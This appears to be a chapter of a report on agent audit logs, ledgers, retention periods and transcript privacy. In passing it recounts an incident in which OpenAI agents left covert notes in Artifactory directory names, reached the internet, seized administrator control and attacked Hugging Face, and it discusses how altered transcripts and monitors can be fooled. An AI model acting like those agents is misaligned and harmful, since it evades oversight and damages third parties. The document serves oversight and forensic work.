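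Records can also lose content without any sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also discards calls with an argument it doesn't accept. In one set of 28 runs, the saved records were missing 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, spread across 19 runs.

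SWE-agent didn't execute the refused calls, but their absence from the log matters because a refused call can be the only sign that an agent attempted something forbidden. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside record and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. Most harness records were therefore fairly accurate, but a reader could not have told which ones were misleading.

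### Readers and altered records

A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong. Dai and colleagues tested this by running five coding harnesses on fourteen small programming tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. They copied 115 of the records and changed each copy by removing, altering or adding one message (for example, turning a failed test into a pass). Three models and twenty human volunteers then judged whether each record was genuine, without seeing the other version.

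| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Genuine records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five genuine records. These rates apply to careful tampering, since the team revised its method of altering records five times, until a Claude model shown both versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5 per cent of the time. The human readers were acquaintances of the researchers, so professional auditors might do better.

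Omissions were especially hard to notice. The team showed two of the models the false aider records, along with honest ones, and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged all 14 records that contained the invented sentence, perhaps because they had no test output to go with it. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, the same number as for the honest records.

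The same models correctly named the software fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs when they had the harness's record, but in at most 17 per cent when they had only the final code. A harness's record can therefore be a good debugging trace and still be poor audit evidence.

The models also overstated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent's own words. Claude classified 87 per cent of the passages it cited as resting on something else, while a mechanical check found 69 per cent. For Gemini the figures were 96 and 41 per cent. An investigator who asks a model to review transcripts should therefore not rely on its rating of how well the evidence supports its conclusions.

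### Comparing the record with an independent ledger

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second record, which they call a ledger, written by a process that the harness doesn't control. A harness has to call the model and act on its computing environment, so the ledger records both. A proxy (a program that relays messages) logs every request to the model and every reply, while a monitor logs each program that starts, how it ends and each file that changes.

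Software then checks each record for messages missing from the other. A message found only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and one found only in the harness's record was invented or altered. Some differences are legitimate because harnesses add their own text, so each format needs a short list of exemptions.

| Test | Alterations reported | Genuine records flagged for added or changed text |
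|---|---|---|
| Aider's 28 false records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New records from five harnesses, with DeepSeek as the agent | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The last two rows are the best evidence. In the second test, the team wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records, and with only the exemptions named in advance, the check would have flagged 37 genuine records. In the later tests, the team could not add exemptions after reading the records. The rules could also detect mismatches, since they flagged all 199 genuine records when the team compared each one with the ledger of a different task.

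The check for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 genuine records in the third test. All 15 were SWE-agent records with missing tool calls, so these were real faults that nobody had planted.

A model that knew the rules then tried to add a false message to each of 100 records. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new text. The other 35 attempts repeated a sentence the agent had produced elsewhere in the run, and all of them passed because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the text. A corrected version allowed each logged message to match only once. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness.

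Logging only the model's messages leaves a larger gap. In another test, a harness changed failed test results into passes before the model saw them, so the ledger recorded the false results too. The environment had recorded each test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed. These codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 controls. A similar check might have exposed some of the false tool results in METR's transcripts, if the agents had been unable to reach the monitor.

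The ledger added little overhead. The proxy delayed each call by about a millisecond. In principle, the ledger needs only 1.08 times as much space as the records it checks, but the team's version used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses kept rewriting their files.

### The limits of a ledger

The Hearsay runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the ledger's accuracy in a run lasting days is uncertain. A harness doesn't send the last tool result of a run back to the model, so the proxy never records that result and only the exit code remains. The check also doesn't cover prompts that the harness writes, and a knowledgeable attacker could hide a fabrication there.

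The larger problem is that whoever runs the ledger can rewrite it, and the comparison would then prove nothing. The model provider may keep its own copy of every call, which its customers cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved these copies for all 708 calls in the third test, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those all matched too, but about a quarter of the calls had no provider copy to check against.

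A model provider's copy of the record is useful to a firm that rents a model from someone else, but much less useful to a frontier developer that tests its own agents. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the harness, the model and the internal servers, so a provider's copy would have been one more OpenAI record. It could still have exposed a dishonest agent or a faulty harness, but it would not have exposed any dishonesty by the company.

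### Three months of missing audit events at OpenAI

Logs can also become incomplete when nobody is trying to hide anything. OpenAI's API Platform, which lets customers' software use its models, has an audit log of administrative changes. OpenAI has reported that this log silently lost events for about three months.

In November 2025, OpenAI split a large program into smaller services. One of them lacked an environment variable, a configuration setting it needed to publish audit events, so it continued to handle customers' requests but dropped the audit events for them.

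OpenAI's alerts should have caught the errors, but an unrelated fault in the publishing system had disrupted the monitoring. The company also had no alert for a fall in the number of audit events, and it learned of the problem from customers.

Engineers opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix at 19:04. Recovering the lost data was harder because Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had no detailed history of database changes when OpenAI requested one the next day, and OpenAI's own change records were incomplete. On 22 February, OpenAI began to reconstruct what it could from the data it still had.

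The fault affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of API keys (secret codes that programs use to identify themselves), changes to users and projects, and invitations. OpenAI could not recover the user or key responsible for each change, the network address or other session details, because they were not recorded anywhere else. For six types of update, OpenAI could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. If someone had given an account extra privileges in December and removed them in January, the restored log might show only the removal.

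A customer investigating a stolen API key would need these details. A hash chain would not have helped, because the events were lost before they reached the log and the entries that did arrive would have passed verification.

OpenAI says its monitoring can now detect errors in publishing events, and that it has added a separate check for unexpected drops in each type of event. It is also using its main database as a second source by storing details there of who made a change. These are sensible fixes for an accidental failure, but they don't give customers an independent record, because OpenAI controls both sources. OpenAI suggests that affected customers consult their own identity and change-management logs.

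### Who should write the event log

Each component of a deployment can record some events well and misses others:

| Writer | What it can record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The whole run, including calls that it blocks | Nobody else can tell what it left out |
| Proxy in front of the model | Prompts, replies, proposed tool calls and the results that return to the model | What really happened when a tool ran |
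| Authorization server | Requests for permission, decisions and approvals | Whether the action followed |
| Gateway | Actions that pass through it, with their arguments | Actions by any other route |
| Receiving service | What arrived and what the service did | Actions that never reach a participating service |

The harness is well placed to write the transcript because it handles every part of the run, but it should not be the only component that writes the event log. The entries that matter most to an auditor should come from the components that permit or carry out an action, so the authorization server should record approvals and the gateway should record effects. Neither should share credentials with the agent or its harness.

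*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one such component, an authorization service that runs outside the agent's runtime. The service adds every permission decision to a single numbered hash chain, and the agent's side has no access to the policy or the keys. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader architecture with recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if entry 43 follows entry 41, a reader can tell that entry 42 is missing.

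Numbering reveals missing entries only if the numbers are assigned before the loss. In OpenAI's case, numbers assigned when entries reached the audit log would have shown no gap, so the service would have had to number each change when making it. Sardianos and colleagues also limit their guarantee to the channels that the recorders cover. A recorder of official messages between agents would have missed the messages in Artifactory's directory names, although a recorder of tool calls could have caught them.

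They therefore want the company to publish, before the system runs, a signed list of the channels it records and the channels it knows it does not record. An investigator could then tell evidence that was never recorded from evidence that has disappeared.

A gateway is also an obvious target, as Artifactory was, so it should send each entry to another machine immediately. It should block dangerous actions until that machine confirms receipt, so that a logging fault stops the action and somebody notices. An outage in the logging system would then also stop legitimate work, so this rule is probably too disruptive for routine reads.

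A well-protected gateway can provide good evidence against an agent or a careless team, but it belongs to the company, so a reader who distrusts the company needs a record written by an outside party. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should write the record. The service signs a receipt containing the time, the type of action, the outcome and hashes of the input and output. It then encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it and publishes it in a transparency log. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond.

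The agent and its operator cannot forge these receipts without a service's key, but they can collude with a dishonest service. An agent that contacts no service produces no receipts. The log's operator can return only ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten will pass every check. To find the missing ones, the owner would have to download the full log, query several independent logs, or get a signed statement that the results are complete. Figuera acknowledges that no service has adopted the scheme and that services have little reason to. For now, the practical outside records are the ordinary logs kept by cloud providers, customers and the services that agents contact.

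### Reconciling two records

A second record is useful only if someone compares it with the first. Zhao recommends that guidance ask every deployment to name a second writer for each class of consequential action and to reconcile the two records routinely. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging but names no such writer. For the e-mail agent, the comparison could work as follows:

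1. The firm decides in advance which actions count, which fields must match and which differences are innocent.
2. The harness gives each e-mail an identifier before sending it, and the authorization server and gateway record the same identifier.
3. Software takes each delivery in the gateway's log and looks for it in the agent's log. A delivery without a match is an omission, or the work of someone else using the account.
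4. It then takes each sent e-mail in the agent's log and looks for a delivery. One without a match may be an invention, or a message that failed on the way.
5. For each matched pair, it compares the recipient, the attachment's hash and the time, and checks that an earlier grant covers them.
6. A person investigates the remainder and marks as undecidable whatever the surviving records cannot settle.

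The second record can be much smaller than the first. For this comparison, the gateway has to record only the recipient and the attachment's hash, not the text of the e-mail or the agent's reasoning.

The firm should reconcile the log with its other records often, because the records that could explain a mismatch may soon disappear. Comparing counts is enough to catch some failures. If OpenAI had compared the number of API keys in its database with the number of key-creation events in its audit log each day, it would probably have found the fault within a day or two of the November migration. Counts can miss errors that cancel out, such as one dropped entry and one invented entry, so the firm should match consequential actions one by one.

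## How long each kind of record is kept

The retention period is the time between writing a record and deleting it. A record helps an investigation only if the company discovers the incident and preserves the record before that period ends. If a company keeps records for 30 days and discovers an incident 28 days after it happened, it has two days to find and copy the relevant records.

### Counting back from 20 July

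OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July 2026. The table uses the dates that OpenAI has published to show how old the records of earlier events were by then, and when a company would have deleted them under two hypothetical retention periods:

| Event in 2026 | Age on 20 July | Deletion after 30 days | Deletion after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message to other agents, 12 May | 69 days | 11 June | 12 November |
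| Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, 26 May | 55 days | 25 June | 26 November |
| Agents gain administrator control, 26 June | 24 days | 26 July | 26 December |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 12 days | 7 August | 8 January 2027 |
| Attack on Hugging Face ends, 13 July | 7 days | 12 August | 13 January 2027 |

With a 30-day retention period, all records from before 20 June would have been lost, including those of how the behaviour began. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. It tried to reach them by attacking Artifactory, and accidentally wrote a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May they had used the shared information to get onto the internet.

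These early records matter because the research model behind most of the July attack was in training while the first message board and the internet access existed. Without the May records, investigators could have described the July message board but would have known much less about where the idea for it came from.

With 30-day retention, the record of the administrator compromise would still have existed on 20 July. If nobody had suspended deletion, that record would have been deleted six days later, before METR's first visit at the end of July, and the last records of the attack would have been deleted on 12 August, at about the time of METR's third visit. Thirty days was therefore long enough for OpenAI to identify its agents, but too short for an outside investigation unless somebody stopped the deletion promptly. Six-month retention would have kept all the records until November.

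The calculation depends on what counts as discovery. An OpenAI team noticed the messages in late May, two weeks after the first one. If the company had treated that as the start of an incident, a 30-day retention period would have preserved the whole history. A company that is slow to act on warnings needs to keep its records longer, and it may not know that it is slow. OpenAI took about three months to find out, from its customers, that its API audit log was losing events.

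### The six-month minimum in the EU

The AI Act sets a minimum retention period for the automatic logs of high-risk systems. Article 19 applies to the provider and Article 26(6) to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. These duties take effect with the other postponed high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

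For a tool that ranks job applicants, the software company and the employer would each have to keep their logs of what the tool did for at least six months. The frontier developer whose model runs inside the tool would normally have no such duty, so it could delete the model's full chain of thought after 30 days.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six-month minimum may expire before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker has built up gradually. If an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory on 10 January and the agent acts on it on 1 August, a company that keeps its logs for exactly six months will have deleted the entry for the memory write three weeks earlier. The company can see what the agent did and perhaps what the instruction was, but not who planted it.

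A longer minimum would help, but a patient attacker can wait out any fixed period. A better rule for memory would be to keep the record of each write for as long as the agent can still read what was written, and then for the normal period. This would add little to the log because most agents write to memory far less often than they read or reason. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the version of any outside data that an agent uses, or a full copy if there are no versions or the agent can change the data. They leave open how long before and after an incident a company needs to log activity.

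The period must also suit the system's purpose, which may mean more than six months in some cases. A bank that expects complaints about its loan decisions a year later would find it hard to argue that six months was appropriate. But the Act gives no formula, so many companies will probably treat the minimum as the standard.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Frontier developers set their own periods for most uses. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* covers saved chats, and OpenAI lists separate periods for its API. Anthropic makes a similar division between consumers, in *How long do you store my data?*, and businesses, in *How long do you store my organization's data?* The main periods for prompts and outputs are:

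| Type of use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days |
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in business products |
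| Flagged use | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm, with no stated maximum | Text for up to 2 years; classifier scores for up to 7 years |
| Zero data retention | Nothing after processing, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Nothing after processing, by agreement; not normally available for the most capable models |

These rules cover customers' data, not the companies' own research runs. Some API features store data for longer because they need it to work. For example, OpenAI keeps the contents of its Conversations service until the customer deletes them.

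Anthropic now keeps business prompts flagged as possible violations of its rules for up to two years. An older policy, *Data input controls and audit*, set the period at 90 days. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that on 28 May 2026 OpenAI gave itself the right to keep deleted business chats beyond 30 days if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

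Anthropic keeps the scores from its classifiers, software that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless, longer than the text itself, which in effect separates event logs from transcripts. In year three, an investigator could still see that a classifier had flagged an account and how high the score was, but could no longer read the conversation to check whether the classifier was right. Flags and scores are enough to show a pattern across accounts but rarely enough to prove what a particular user did.

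The companies sometimes keep administrative records no longer than content. OpenAI keeps the logs on its compliance platform for only 30 days and tells business customers who want them for longer to download them continuously. A customer that has not set up the download and discovers a problem after six weeks may therefore have lost both its event log and the transcripts. Anthropic lets Enterprise account owners set the retention period for chats, with a minimum of 30 days. It permanently deletes chats that pass the chosen period.

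### Zero retention and the most capable models

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. However soon an incident is discovered, the provider will no longer have the text, so an investigator has to rely on whatever the customer kept. OpenAI excludes only customer content from its abuse logs under this arrangement, so some metadata can remain.

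In 2026 the two companies began to change these arrangements because of what their newest models could do. Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs for 30 days for models it designates as covered, even if the customer previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable from version 5 onwards, most recently the 5.2 models on 9 November. Older models remain available with zero retention. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that a customer can limit retention to the workspaces that use a covered model.

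Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Each prompt may look like an isolated oddity. Just as a six-month log can miss a slow compromise, a 30-day window can miss an attack spread over a longer period, because two requests five weeks apart are never in the window together.

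OpenAI took a different position in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It agreed that some risks appear only across several interactions, but promised to keep offering zero retention. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, searches related interactions for misuse while the text stays on customer-controlled infrastructure. OpenAI receives a signal with the type and severity of the risk.

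Anthropic moved closer to this position in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. Until the system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications.

In both systems, someone still keeps the text for a while. "Zero data retention" describes only what the provider stores, so a transcript may still exist elsewhere. This could help investigations, because a bank that keeps its transcripts for a year would have better evidence than a provider that deletes them after 30 days. But it also makes the evidence less predictable. Anthropic's monitoring covers a "rolling window" whose length the announcement does not specify, and The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own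 retention policies.

OpenAI's promise also has exceptions, which let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. Under one exception, it then keeps their content encrypted and closed to human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, it may keep and review content that its classifiers flag, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Because OpenAI must give notice first, customers aren't surprised, but retention starts too late to capture whatever raised the concern.

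### Legal holds

A legal hold is a duty to stop deleting records that may be evidence, and it overrides the normal retention period. In the United States, the duty usually begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without a court order.

*The New York Times* obtained an unusually broad hold in its copyright case against OpenAI when a federal judge ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted them as possible evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, which angered users who thought those chats were gone. The software engineer Simon Willison predicted that some paying API customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order did not affect.

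A second judge rejected OpenAI's objection in June. In October, the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to keep new chats as of 26 September, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved and continue preserving chats from accounts the newspaper had flagged. It has since returned to deleting chats within 30 days of a user's request, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them.

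A hold can preserve only records that still exist, so what this one saved depended heavily on the ordinary retention rules. On a 30-day deletion schedule, an order in mid-May could save chats that users had deleted since about mid-April, but not chats deleted earlier. The order also did not apply to API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs OpenAI was not storing.

The hold was broad because nobody could tell in advance which chats contained newspaper articles, so OpenAI had to keep the private conversations of a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the case. A good event log allows narrower holds when the relevant runs share a recorded feature. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI could in principle have held every transcript of an agent that had contacted Artifactory during certain weeks and let unrelated ones expire. An event log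 would have been less useful in the copyright case, where the relevant feature was the text itself.

After the Hugging Face incident, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states asked OpenAI on 3 August 2026 to preserve eleven categories of material, with no start date for any of them. The categories include everything related to the intrusion, the unreleased model, earlier intrusions by its agents, any past use of ExploitGym, notes that agents left for later versions of themselves, and staff complaints about safeguards. The attorneys general warned that failure to preserve the material could lead to spoliation sanctions, which are court penalties for losing or destroying evidence.

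The letter is a request, not a court order, but it makes it very hard for OpenAI to claim later that it did not expect litigation. OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence had probably begun by 21 July, when it announced its agents' involvement. If the company had waited for the letter, a 30-day retention period would already have removed the records of the first message, which was 83 days old by 3 August, and of the administrator compromise, which was 38 days old. When the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, even the newest records of the attack were six weeks old.

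Much of the material on the list, such as decisions to continue a test and complaints about safeguards, is usually in e-mails and chat messages between employees rather than in event logs or transcripts. Those messages have their own retention periods. A company that keeps its agents' transcripts for two years but deletes staff messages after 30 days could show what the agents did but have trouble explaining why nobody stopped them.

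### Fixed, risk-based and alert-based periods

Storage costs are a smaller obstacle to long retention than they may seem. Suppose that a developer handles a million agent runs a day, each with 50 logged events and a transcript of 100,000 tokens. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, the events take up about 26 gigabytes a day. At roughly four bytes per token, the transcripts take up 400 gigabytes. The costs below assume a price of $20 per terabyte per month:

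| Retention period | Events | Transcripts | Monthly cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.8 TB | 12 TB | About $250 |
| Six months | 4.7 TB | 73 TB | About $1,600 |
| Two years | 19 TB | 292 TB | About $6,200 |

Real costs would be higher, because images, backups and copies of the agent's files add to the total. Careless design can add more. An agent normally sends the whole conversation so far with each call to the model, so a developer that stores every request in full would store the first message of a 50-call run 50 times, and the transcripts would take about 25 times as much space. Even then, keeping six months of transcripts would cost under $40,000 a month, which is little for a company that can serve a million agent runs a day. Privacy is a stronger reason to delete transcripts early. Searching them is also expensive, as METR found.

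The simplest approach is to keep each class of record for a fixed period. Customers know what to expect, and an auditor can easily check whether the company follows its rule. But the same period applies to a recipe request and an attempted break-in, so if it is long enough for the break-in, the company also keeps many harmless requests for that long.

A company can instead set the retention period by risk, as Anthropic does when it requires 30 days for its most capable models. This works well if the company can identify the risky runs beforehand. In OpenAI's case, the first message came from a training run in which an agent needed a protein database. A policy that kept only the cybersecurity tests, the obvious choice, for six months would have lost that run's records. For a developer's internal runs, the model and its access to tools are therefore better guides to risk than the subject of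 the task. Internal transcripts also tend to contain less of customers' private text, so keeping them all is easier to justify.

A third approach is to delete most records after a short default period and keep those connected with an alert for much longer. Anthropic's rule for flagged text works this way. If the developer in the example above kept 1 per cent of transcripts for two years because of alerts and deleted the other 99 per cent after 30 days, it would store about 15 terabytes instead of 292.

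This approach depends on somebody noticing a problem before the records are deleted. With a 30-day default, a hold placed when OpenAI's team saw the messages on about 26 May would have saved records back to 26 April. A hold placed after the network scanning alert on 27 June would have reached back only to 28 May, two days after agents first got onto the internet through Artifactory. A hold can also be too narrow. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the storage of the compromised server, but an investigator would also need the transcripts of the agents that had used it. An alert should therefore extend retention for every run that shares a server, a credential or a message with the suspicious one, at least until somebody has looked at the records.

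For a frontier developer, a combination of fixed periods and case-by-case extensions is probably best. Event logs are small and less sensitive, so a fixed period of two years or more is reasonable, and they can help investigators identify which transcripts they need. Transcripts of internal agents with access to powerful tools could have a fixed period of at least six months. Customers' transcripts could expire after 30 days unless an alert or a legal hold extends them. Debug traces can usually be deleted within days, as AWS recommends, as long as the same alerts can preserve the traces of suspicious runs.

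The event log should also record each deletion, with the identifier of the deleted transcript, its hash, the date and the rule that applied. An investigator who finds a transcript missing can then check whether it expired on schedule or somebody removed it early.

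## Protecting sensitive prompts and limiting who inside the company reads them

Each extra month of retention gives investigators more time, but it also leaves more private text for an employee to misuse or an intruder to steal. A company can reduce this risk by storing less text, making the stored text harder to read, or letting fewer people open it, but all of these measures can also hinder investigators.

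### What the records can contain

People tell chatbots things they would tell few people. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, including medical and psychological questions. Those pages came from shared chats rather than a leaked log, but an AI developer's transcripts contain the same kind of text.

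An agent's transcript also contains text that the user never typed. When the wholesaler's clerk asks about overdue invoices, the search result lists the names and debts of customers who may not know that an AI system is involved. A coding agent reads trade secrets in the files it edits, and it may print a configuration file with a password in it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a collection of agent transcripts for research on why agents fail, treats the inputs and outputs of each step as essential for finding the cause of a failure, but warns that they can expose private information or a company's internal methods. The collection uses public tasks without personal data to avoid this problem, but a company investigating a real incident has to work with the transcripts from that incident.

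The chain of thought can reveal more than the agent's actions. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models from 2024 on tasks that involved private records and checked where details irrelevant to the task ended up. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such details appeared in tool calls in 74 of 100 scenarios and in the logged reasoning in 85. So in at least 11 scenarios, they appeared in the logged reasoning but not in the tool calls. Newer models may be more careful about what they send to tools, but any model that reasons about private data in text will leave that data in its transcript.

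### Why debug traces leak

A developer can log a whole request with one line of code, without deciding which fields the trace needs. Code reviewers are likely to pay more attention to what the program does than to what it logs. The output then goes to search tools, test servers and laptops, because a trace is useful only if developers can access it easily.

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a recent example in *CVE-2026-15574* (2026). A program that relays requests to language models wrote every chat in full to its permanent logs, along with the credentials sent with each request. Anyone with permission to read the logs could read the conversations and use the credentials to pose as the users.

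### Passwords in Facebook's logs

Meta normally stores Facebook passwords in scrambled form, but in January 2019 it discovered that its logs contained the passwords of tens of millions of EU users in readable form. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Summary of Decision of the Data Protection Commission* (2024) describes two discoveries, both involving Facebook Lite, a small version of the app. An internal security review found the first set of passwords on 7 January. The second, much larger set was found on 31 January and resulted from code changes in November and December 2018.

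Meta already had a filter that replaced likely passwords with meaningless text before data reached a log. The Facebook Lite server had no such filter because Meta expected it to pass its data to another server, which would do the filtering. Instead, the Facebook Lite server logged the data directly.

The Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million in September 2024: €75 million for inadequate security, €8 million for not reporting a breach within 72 hours, and €8 million for not documenting the breaches. Meta had argued that there was no breach to report, and its own investigation had found no evidence of abuse. When the commission announced the fine, it noted that nobody outside the company had access to the passwords (Irish Data Protection Commission, 2024). It still decided that making them available to employees was an unauthorised disclosure in itself.

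An AI developer that finds customers' passwords in its debug traces therefore can't assume that the problem is purely internal. But the decision doesn't make every logged prompt a breach, because it relied partly on Meta's own policy against storing readable passwords, and many developers' policies openly allow them to store prompts.

The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported much larger figures from an unnamed Facebook employee. According to this source, more than 20,000 employees could search the logs, which contained the passwords of 200 to 600 million users, and some of the files dated from 2012. These figures cover users worldwide and more of Facebook's services than the Irish inquiry did, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

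### DeepSeek's open log database

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz took only minutes to find a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Its log_stream table had more than a million entries, dating back to 6 January. They included chat histories and API keys in plain text, and details of DeepSeek's internal services.

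The table seems to have held debug traces, or at least a mixture of traces and logs. One column was called "span_name", a tracing term, and one of the database's two internet addresses began with "dev", a common abbreviation for development. The chats were probably stored as a side effect of logging whole requests, without anyone deciding to archive conversations.

Anyone who found the database had full control over it and could have read, changed or deleted its entries. The table therefore could not be trusted as evidence of what had happened on DeepSeek's servers unless the company had a protected copy. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz limited its own queries for ethical reasons, and its account does not establish whether anyone else had accessed the database earlier.

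An exposed server can leak users' data even if its logs are deleted within days. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes an open server at Vyro AI, a maker of chatbot apps, that held only two to seven days of logs. It contained 116 gigabytes of user data from live and development systems, and new entries arrived in real time. Someone who copied the logs every few days could have built a longer history than the company kept.

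### Leaving content out and redacting it

The most reliable way to prevent such leaks is to omit content from the logs, as OpenTelemetry does by default. But a company that recorded no content anywhere could not explain why, for example, its agent sent a file to the press.

A company can instead redact the content, removing the sensitive parts before storing the rest. Simple redaction software looks for patterns, such as the 16 digits of a payment card, so it works poorly on text written by models, which often paraphrase. In 184 of the 226 leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted by type, the model had reworded the private information, for example by mentioning that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code.

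Redaction can also interfere with an agent's work if it applies to live messages. In a test with 120 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues masked unnecessary private fields in the messages and shared memory of groups of agents. The share of runs with a leak in these channels fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. If a company redacts only the logged copy, the agents can work normally, but investigators won't have the redacted details.

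In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how changes to a trace affect debugging and privacy. They ran small data-processing jobs for invented customers, planted faults in most of them and prepared 15 versions of each run's trace. One program read a version and tried to repair the fault, while another tried to work out whose data the job had requested.

In one run, the job should have returned 64 records belonging to customer A but returned 16 belonging to customer B. Pattern-based redaction had removed both customers' identifiers from the main fields, so the repair program could not detect the mismatch and did not fix the fault. But the redacted trace still contained A's e-mail address in an encoded form, which the attacking program decoded.

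| Version of the trace | Faulty runs with correct output afterwards (of 210) | Runs that exposed the customer's full identifier or e-mail address (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 210 | 240 |
| Common patterns redacted | 140 | 163 |
| Customer fields deleted | 140 | 226 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms that change with each run | 210 | 0 |

Twenty of the 210 faulty runs produced the correct output without a repair, so metadata alone led to a successful repair in 95 of the other 190.

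The last two versions did much better because they removed the names but still showed how the records were related. A comparison fact is a statement such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". A pseudonym replaces customer A's name with the same meaningless token throughout the run, so a reader can see that two records have different owners without learning who they are.

These results are somewhat optimistic because the repair program looked for the same kinds of fault that the comparison facts described, and the pseudonyms covered every identifier format that the attacking program searched for. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote a second repair program independently and tried it on 42 other faulty runs. It succeeded in all 42 with pseudonyms and in 39 with comparison facts. Pseudonyms are probably the better choice for incidents, because comparison facts cover only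 the questions somebody thought of beforehand.

A pseudonym that stays the same across runs shows which runs concern the same customer. That would help an investigator follow a slow attack, but it would also help an intruder build a profile of the customer. Changing the pseudonym for each run made runs harder to link in two of the three types of job tested. In the third, an attacking program could still link them quite reliably.

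Metadata can also identify people. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could pick out the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever of the 15 versions the company had shared. Removing seven counters from the version with comparison facts stopped this attack without preventing any repairs. Event logs consist largely of such metadata, so a company should check whether it needs every count in them.

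### Hashing the content

A company can also store a hash of a prompt and delete the prompt. An investigator then can't read the prompt, but can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine. If the newspaper in Zhao's example handed over the attachment it had received, an investigator could use the hash in the log to check whether it was the file the agent had sent.

Hashing does not hide short or predictable text well. An ordinary computer can calculate millions of hashes a second, so it can try every possible nine-digit identity number in minutes and find the one that matches. Including a key in the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret. Xu and colleagues used keyed hashes for some of their tokens.

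Hashes are more useful as an addition to stored content than as a replacement. Brömme recommends keeping sensitive prompts and raw transcripts in storage that the company controls and sending only their hashes to an outside service. This protects the text from that service, but the company still has to protect it from its own staff and from intruders.

### A separate key for each event

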